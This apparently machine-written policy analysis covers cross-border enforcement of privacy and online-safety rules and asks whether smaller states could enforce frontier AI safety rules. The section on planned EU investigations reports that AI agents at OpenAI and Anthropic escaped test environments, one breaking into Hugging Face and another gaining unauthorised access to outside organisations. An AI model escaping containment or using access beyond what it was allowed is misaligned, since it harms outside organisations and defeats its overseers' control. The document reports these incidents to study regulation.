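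Technical skills are scarce too. The browser company Brave counted the technology specialists at Europe's authorities in *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) and concluded that governments had not given regulators the tools to enforce the law. Such specialists would help in a case like Clearview's, but they would still need access to the company's systems. In June 2025, Irish officials checked compliance with an order about CCTV cameras by visiting Sligo County Council's control rooms. Australian officials could not do the same at Clearview without American consent.

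Most authorities' budgets have grown. Van Bael & Bellis' *Commission Report on Six Years Application of GDPR* (2024), a law firm's summary of an official review, records that all but one of the EU's data protection authorities reported an increase, which exceeded 50% in 13 member states. But *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, a notice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports that underfunding and a lack of staff hamper the authorities' work. FRA interviewed 70 of their representatives, from all 27 member states, in 2022 and 2023. Both findings can be true if the work has grown faster than the budgets, as it did in Ireland in 2025.

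The privacy group noyb doubts that resources are the main problem and blames a lack of political will. It points out in *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 that authority had almost €37 million to spend and imposed fines of €1.98 million.

The Dutch example is limited because the figures on fines stop in 2023. In May 2024 the same authority fined Clearview €30.5 million, about 15 times the total of all the fines it issued in 2023. But that fine is also weak evidence for bigger budgets, since Clearview was not known to have paid any of it.

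A lack of resources seems to have played a limited role in these cases. A staff shortage can explain why a regulator opens few cases or takes six years over one, and it probably contributed to the closure of Britain's app store cases. It does not explain why eSafety won its longer case, or why 4chan has not paid.

### A rule for deciding whether to continue

The explanations fit together better as parts of one decision than as rivals. A regulator weighing whether to go on with a case can compare what it expects to gain from this point with what it expects to lose:

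p × q × V > C + (1 − p) × D

Here p is the chance of winning, q is the chance that a win changes the firm's conduct, and V is the value of that change to the public. C is the cost of continuing, excluding money already spent. D is the damage a bad precedent would do, which the regulator suffers only if it loses. The regulator should continue if the left side is larger.

The figures below are invented. In the ordinary case, the regulator has a 60% chance of winning, and a win has a 50% chance of producing a change in conduct worth £20 million to the public. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × £20 million, or £6 million. Continuing the case costs £2 million, and a 40% chance of a precedent that does £5 million of damage adds another £2 million in expected costs.

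| Invented case | p | q | V | C | D | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | Continue |
| Firm adds a geoblock | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | Stop |
| Breach almost unprovable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Stop |
| No local assets | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | Stop |
| Narrower demand | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.05 | 2.5 | Continue |

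The geoblock in this example removes four-fifths of the harm, so winning the case would remove at most the remaining fifth. The regulator might therefore drop the case even though the firm broke the law and has paid nothing. Ofcom had fewer options with the suicide forum, because the geoblock also removed its legal ground for a blocking order.

A breach that is hard to prove gives the regulator more reason to stop, because it both lowers the chance of winning and raises the chance of a bad precedent. If the other figures in the ordinary case stay the same, the regulator should stop once its chance of winning falls below about 47%.

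The last row shows how a modest demand can be the better choice. The conduct at stake is worth only a quarter as much, but the regulator will probably win and the firm will probably comply. eSafety's questionnaire resembled this case, while its demand for worldwide removal resembled one with a large V and a small p.

The formula omits the value of a good precedent, which was probably one reason Britain's ICO kept pursuing Clearview. If the invented firm has no local assets but a favourable ruling would be worth £8 million in later cases, the expected benefit rises from £1.2 million to £6 million. The regulator should then continue the case.

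A regulator deciding whether to drop a case should also consider how other firms will react. If it drops every case that falls just below its threshold for action, companies learn how to stay below that threshold, for example by adding a geoblock late or keeping no records. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) argues that large maximum fines deter little without "a credible chance of enforcement". A regulator that judges each case on its own can therefore underestimate the value of pursuing it.

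Foreign retaliation is harder to include. An independent authority might leave out a tariff that falls on exporters, while a government minister would not.

No regulator has published such a calculation for any of these cases, and anyone can choose figures afterwards to justify a regulator's decision. The rule is more useful for asking what would have changed the decision. In Australia's Clearview case, a way to test the database would have raised p but left q very low. For the Wakeley posts, a narrower order would have raised both p and q.

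### What the studies counted

Most enforcement statistics count decisions, and the results depend heavily on which ones they count. Ireland is far ahead of every other country in the total value of its fines, but near the bottom in the share of cases that end in one. According to noyb, that share was 0.26% in Ireland between 2018 and 2023, compared with 6.84% in Slovakia, the highest, and an average of 1.3%. The average includes every sort of complaint, and many complaints do not call for a fine.

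*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of online tracking, classes Germany and Spain as high-enforcement countries. It also cites 833 EU fines, totaling €3.01 billion by March 2026, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. That total may include fines that firms are contesting and may never pay, so it measures how active regulators are rather than what they achieve.

Another approach is to look at what companies do. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) compares countries by how many websites show cookie banners with no option to refuse. It identifies 287 cookie cases in a public database and tests whether compliance correlates with the number of cases in a country or with official guidance. Anyone can inspect a banner without the firm's help, which makes this a better measure of conduct than fines. The method is less useful for Clearview or OpenAI, because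 outsiders cannot see their databases and training data. A country with many cases may also have more careful companies, so a correlation would not prove that enforcement had improved compliance.

EU cooperation figures suggest more activity. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 414 new cross-border cases and 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* gives 350 new cases for the year before. For the second year running, the board had no disputes between authorities to settle, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus. Such consensus would be a change for Ireland. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) calculated that other authorities had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-level investigations because they wanted tougher action.

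However, a final decision does not have to be a penalty. Ireland alone reported 163 amicable resolutions through the one-stop-shop procedure in 2025. These figures also cover cooperation inside Europe, where the authorities have a duty to help one another but not to help a regulator in Canada or Australia.

A newer study, Kastlová's *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (2026), examines cooperation with countries outside the European Economic Area and compares the tools available to privacy regulators with those in consumer and competition law. Captain Compliance's *Unlocking Global Data Protection* (2026) notes that 18 authorities answered the study's questionnaire and describes cooperation as an "untapped potential". Better cooperation is more likely to help regulators obtain evidence than collect fines.

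Some cases suggest that collecting fines matters less than research implies. Li and Zhang argue in *Does the EU GDPR really bite?* that the failure to collect the largest fines threatens the law's power to deter. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. Yet OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 long before it faced a fine, and several pornography sites added age checks without paying their fines. The survey is a poor guide to firms like 4chan because it asked people what would influence their own companies, most of which presumably have offices and bank accounts in Europe.

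Every count also depends on what regulators choose to publish. Surfshark (2026) cites a 2025 article by Baquero and colleagues, who ranked 23 authorities by how fully they disclose their fines. Some disclosed them comprehensively, others selectively and infrequently. Ireland's list is unusually useful because it gives the status of each fine, so readers can see that the billions in uncollected fines are under appeal.

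## Whether smaller states could enforce frontier AI safety rules

Most regulators in the earlier cases were responding to something a firm had already done to people in their country, such as copying their photographs or showing them a violent video. Frontier AI safety rules apply earlier, requiring developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe risks, reduce them and report what goes wrong, if possible before anyone is hurt.

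South Korea and the EU both have frontier AI safety rules in force, but neither is known to have fined a developer under them. The main evidence on whether a smaller state could enforce similar rules is therefore older cases against foreign technology firms. A smaller state here means one whose market the developer could leave without serious loss, so whether a country counts as small depends on the firm.

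### Duties a state could check alone

Laws differ, but frontier rules usually contain some mix of these duties:

| Duty | What a host state could check alone | What it would need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a local representative | Whether the developer has done so | Nothing |
| File a safety plan | Whether the plan arrived and covers the required subjects | Records of whether staff follow it |
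| Assess risks | Whether a released model behaves as the assessment claims | Tests of unreleased models, and of released ones without safeguards |
| Report incidents | Harm inside the country, if victims come forward | Incidents in the developer's own systems or abroad |
| Give access for testing | Whether the developer gave access | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |

Duties to file documents are the easiest to enforce. An official can see that a safety plan is missing, much as Australia's eSafety could see which of its questions X had not answered. It is much harder to find out whether the developer follows the plan.

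A state can also test any model its residents can use. If a developer says its model will not help people write malware, a few skilled testers with ordinary subscriptions can try to make it help. They would learn little about a model the developer has not released.

Even the question of which models the rules cover can depend on the developer's own figures. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

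6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

Developers of closed models rarely publish either number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter on this problem from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They told EU leaders that the most demanding duties in EU law depend on what developers report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. A smaller state would find it harder to build that capacity.

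### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the English translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The decree that accompanies the Act sets a computing threshold. The law firm Cooley writes in its guide *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) that operators of systems above the threshold may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

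Besides computing power, the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The ministry is not known to have named one since, so the duties closest to frontier safety may not yet have applied to anyone.

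The Act covers foreign systems that affect users or markets in Korea. A foreign operator must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in total revenue in the previous year
- 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in revenue from AI services in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

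The ministry has been gentle in enforcing this duty. 이 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea, in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, that only Anthropic had appointed and registered a representative by 7 August. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished registering. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign firms before the end of the year, ask why they were late and encourage them to register. People in the industry thought that firms already in regular contact with the ministry saw no urgent need to register formally. Some firms may also have been waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules.

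The ministry can impose only weak penalties on these firms. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, and the Act contains no criminal penalties. Asia News Network reports that the ministry can fine a firm only if it has ignored a corrective order, but the Korean law firm Shin & Kim lists the fine as the sanction for failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not fine or investigate firms except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

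IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the regime "largely an empty shell". One of its objections is that only the largest foreign firms meet the thresholds for having to appoint a representative. That matters less for frontier safety, because the leading developers are very large. The small fine is a more serious weakness. But South Korea chose a light law that it could later strengthen, so its record so far does not show what a smaller state could achieve with tougher powers.

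### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger enforcement powers. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can demand access to the source code and weights (the trained parameters) of a model it is evaluating, and to the computers that run it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the Commission's testers were doing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

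The regulation also requires the Commission to issue a decision when it closes proceedings against a developer. The Commission can reopen them if the developer breaks a binding commitment, if it supplied misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. Nigeria's privacy regulator kept no such right to reopen its case when it settled with Meta.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report things that no outside test would reveal.

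### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the European Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

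The Commission later asked the two companies for more information. Uuk's newsletter lists its questions, which included how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters carried the story the same day. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

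The companies' replies suggest that the Commission has enough power to make them engage. Its legal reach is less certain, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly.

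The lawyers' reading protects ordinary research. A developer should be able to run a dangerous test in a sealed environment without breaking the law. But a test that breaks into another company's computers is no longer contained, and it harms outsiders. The Commission's case will be stronger if it can connect the failures to models the companies already sell in Europe, because the duty to assess those models clearly applies.

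A smaller state that copied the EU's law would face the same uncertainty. It could avoid this by requiring developers to report any test that reaches an outside system, whether or not the model is on sale. That would solve the problem of legal reach, but the state would still have to find out about the incident.

### How frontier risks differ from harmful content

Ofcom accepted a geoblock to protect British users from the suicide forum. A similar block would do much less against a dangerous AI model. If a developer stopped serving customers in Portugal, that would prevent only some misuse by people inside the country. A criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a Portuguese hospital, and an agent that escaped from a test in California could still reach the hospital's computers.

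Britain may already have seen an attack of this kind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced an urgent investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If so, restricting which models people in Britain can buy might not have stopped the attack, because the attackers could have been anywhere.

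A geoblock is even less useful against a developer that publishes its model's weights. Anyone can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model without the developer's help. A regulator could still punish the developer, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

Evidence would also be hard to get. Outsiders had no access to Clearview's database, but people could suspect that their own photographs were in it. With an unreleased model, people outside the developer may not even know it exists. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their summer incidents themselves. A victim may notice a break-in without being able to tell that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was.

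Delay also does more damage in frontier AI cases. WhatsApp will still be operating when its appeal in Ireland ends, but an AI developer could replace the model in dispute several times during an appeal of that length. An order about one model would have little effect by then, so a useful order would have to cover the developer's procedures for testing and containing every model.

Unlike 4chan and Clearview, the leading AI developers have a lot of foreign business to lose, which helps regulators. They sell subscriptions and business services around the world, and their corporate customers may hesitate to rely on a supplier that openly breaks local law.

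### When leaving is cheaper than paying

How much a developer wants to stay in a market depends on what the market is worth. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

If a country that supplies 0.5% of a developer's annual worldwide revenue adopted the EU's maximum fine of 3% of that revenue, the fine could equal six years of the developer's revenue in that country (3 ÷ 0.5 = 6). A developer with $68 billion in worldwide revenue would earn $340 million a year there and could be fined $2.04 billion. The ratio depends only on the two percentages, so it would be the same for a developer of any size.

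| Assumed share of Anthropic's revenue | Local revenue per year | A 3% fine equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $68 million | 30 years of local revenue |
| 0.5% | $340 million | 6 years |
| 2% | $1.36 billion | 18 months |
| 5% | $3.4 billion | About 7 months |
| 20% | $13.6 billion | About 8 weeks |

The comparison is worse for the regulator if it uses profit. If Anthropic kept 30 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving these customers, it would earn $102 million a year from the country and need 20 years to earn back the fine. Future profit is also worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, earning $102 million every year forever is worth $1.02 billion today, half the fine.

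Growth can reverse this result. If the local profit grew by 5% a year forever, its present value would be $102 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $2.04 billion, equal to the fine. Anthropic's sales have recently grown much faster than that, although no firm can sustain such growth indefinitely. A developer that expects the market to grow quickly may therefore accept a fine that is very large relative to this year's sales.

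These figures also leave out several things:

- The 3% is a maximum, and regulators can fine far less, as the EU did with Google in July 2026.
- Leaving does not cancel a fine. It saves the money only if the developer takes its assets out of the country's reach.
- The developer could stay and appeal, as the largest platforms do in Ireland.
- Other governments would be watching. Paying might encourage them to impose similar fines, while leaving might alarm customers elsewhere.

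A threat to leave is not proof that a firm will go, either, as Meta's continued presence in Nigeria shows.

South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,300 is too small to make any developer leave the country, since it equals less than ten seconds of Anthropic's worldwide revenue. But a developer that did not care about its reputation or its relations with the government would also have little financial reason to obey.

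A smaller state could aim for a middle amount by basing the fine on local revenue. In the 0.5% example, a fine of 10% of local sales would be $34 million. Few developers would abandon a growing market over that sum, and it would easily exceed the cost of filing a safety plan. But a major change in how the developer trains or contains its models would cost more than the fine, so the developer might prefer to pay the fine each year.

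### Local assets, contracts and representatives

A state can collect a fine more easily if the developer owns something there. A data centre is an attractive target because it is expensive and hard to move. However, developers often rent computing power, so the building and machines may belong to another company. The state could order that company to stop serving the developer, as British courts can order internet providers to block a site. But the developer might then serve the same customers from abroad, and other technology companies might decide not to build in the country.

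Public procurement avoids some of these difficulties. A government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer shares its risk assessments, reports incidents and allows testing. If the developer breaks these terms, the government can stop paying. It could also sue for its losses like any other customer, and a foreign court would have less reason to reject that claim than to refuse to enforce a fine.

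A change in South Korean law could increase the government's influence as a buyer of AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The change is meant to promote the industry, but the government could attach safety conditions to what it buys. However, a developer that does not want the contract can refuse the conditions.

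As a condition of market access, a smaller state could require every developer that wants local customers to provide a safety plan or undergo an independent test before selling a model there. It would then have to exclude any developer that refused, and its own businesses would lose a tool that their foreign competitors could still use. The EU can threaten exclusion more credibly because developers have more to lose there.

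Local representatives help a regulator deliver its notices, but they do not necessarily give it anything to seize. South Korea's draft decree let a company appoint a law firm as its representative, according to The Asia Business Daily. A law firm can pass on a notice, but it doesn't control the model or own the developer's assets.

Korean officials have faced this problem under the country's privacy law. They found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had a Korean subsidiary but had appointed a law firm or a separate company as their local representative. The regulator advised them to appoint the subsidiary, which the law now requires. A bill introduced in May would give subsidiaries similar priority under the AI Basic Act.

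Korea's competition authority has also told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives for consumer disputes and official inquiries by 21 January 2027. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that firms that fail to do so may face immediate investigation. OpenAI may therefore need a representative under three Korean laws, and it would be simpler if the same subsidiary could serve under all of them.

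### Joint enforcement and borrowed findings

Smaller states could make leaving less attractive to a developer by acting together. Ten countries that each supply 0.5% of its worldwide revenue supply 5% together. A single shared fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal about seven months of the developer's revenue from the group, while the same fine imposed by one country alone would equal six years of its revenue there. But if each country imposed its own 3% fine, the total would be 30% of worldwide revenue, and leaving all ten would be as attractive as leaving one. The countries would therefore need a joint penalty, or at least a common limit on their total fines.

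Joint investigations, like the Canadian one into Clearview, are easier to arrange than joint fines. A group of regulators could send a developer one set of questions and share the cost of specialists. Each country would still need the legal power to ask those questions, and some would need new laws before they could share confidential answers.

In the EU, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models for all 27 member countries, so a small state such as Malta does not have to act against OpenAI alone. National authorities can also ask a panel of independent scientists for help with their own AI Act cases, under rules the Commission adopted in 2025. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

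Even the EU's capacity is modest. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. Portugal's entire data protection authority has about as many staff as that safety group.

A country outside the EU could use the Commission's findings instead of repeating its work. For example, its law could bar public bodies from buying a model while the developer is in breach of a final EU decision. This would cost the country little, and the developer would already have had a chance to defend itself before the Commission.

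However, the country would have to wait for the Commission and would get nothing if the Commission closed the case. Italy's ChatGPT case shows the risk of depending on another regulator, since it passed to Ireland and has had no public result so far. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so a foreign authority might see only the public version of a decision. The developer would probably want details of how an agent escaped removed from that version.

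### Testing by agreement

Britain has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models before release with the developers' consent. This gives officials evidence that a regulator without such an agreement might never see. Developers have reasons to agree, since the institute may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do, and a good result may reassure customers.

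The arrangement depends on the goodwill of the developer, which can limit what the testers see, delay access or withdraw altogether. The institute may hesitate to publish harsh criticism if it fears losing access to the next model. The EU's regulation deals with some of these problems by setting deadlines for access and forbidding technical limits that would seriously hinder an evaluation. It also requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert has recently had a contract with the developer.

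Testing is also expensive. The latest British budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Few smaller states could come close to that. Burnham has offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, which could help them assess models without building their own institute.

The most practical arrangement may be for several governments to agree on one set of tests and have the British institute or a similar body run them. The developer would not have to repeat the tests in each country, and smaller states would get better evidence than they could obtain alone. The developer would still have to let those states see the results.

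### How much influence smaller states could have

The optimistic case is largely that complying in one more country costs a developer little. Once a developer has written a risk assessment for the EU, it can send a copy to South Korea for almost nothing. It would have little reason to leave a profitable market, even a small one, to avoid doing so. Anthropic's registration in Korea fits this argument, because the company complied during a grace period when it faced almost no risk of a fine.

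Smaller states can also protect people far beyond their borders by warning each other about the incident reports they receive. A country where a developer has staff might also hear from a whistleblower before larger regulators do. American officials do not oppose every foreign AI rule. The International Trade Administration, for example, advises American companies to document their risk management and appoint a Korean representative where Korean law requires one.

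Sceptics can reply that this leaves smaller states following the EU. These states can get copies of what the EU has already obtained, but if they ask for something more expensive, such as stronger security around unreleased models, the developer has a reason to refuse or leave. The most important decisions are made in the developer's home country, where a smaller state cannot inspect a data centre without the home government's consent.

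A developer's home government may also retaliate, so a smaller state that depends on the American market might drop a strong case against an American developer to protect its exports.

A smaller state acting alone probably cannot enforce rules that would change how a developer trains or contains its models, because it lacks the evidence and economic weight to prevail against a developer that resists. Disclosure rules are probably easier to enforce. Demands for existing risk assessments, incident reports and test results take little work to meet, and a missing document is easy to prove. These demands would have more force if several countries made them in the same form, because the developer could then satisfy them all with one response.

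Disclosure is useful only if somebody can judge what the developer sends. A ministry without specialists might receive an accurate warning about a dangerous model and not understand it.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement to do some of what individual states cannot. Burnham plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he has presented Britain as an honest broker. The government has announced four aims, which it calls guardrails:

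1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third aims would help smaller states most, because they concern information those states find hard to get. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Common standards would let a small regulator compare developers and spot a missing test, even if it could not run the test itself.

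The announcement does not explain how anyone would enforce the compact. If it is only a statement of principles, a developer could ignore it more easily than a Korean corrective order. The compact would be much stronger if developers' home countries agreed to write its duties into their own laws. Their courts can compel a developer to obey, and leaving its home market would harm it far more than leaving a small foreign one.

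Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. The EU has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump to support global rules, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The EU hopes the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said working with Congress would take time.

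The open letter to EU leaders supports Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The board could help smaller states if it gave them access to shared evidence, but it too would need a way to make developers hand that evidence over.

Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would reduce the risk that developers avoid one country's rules, which is a reason to wait. But negotiations could take years, and in the meantime the AI Security Institute must rely on developers to let it test their unreleased models.
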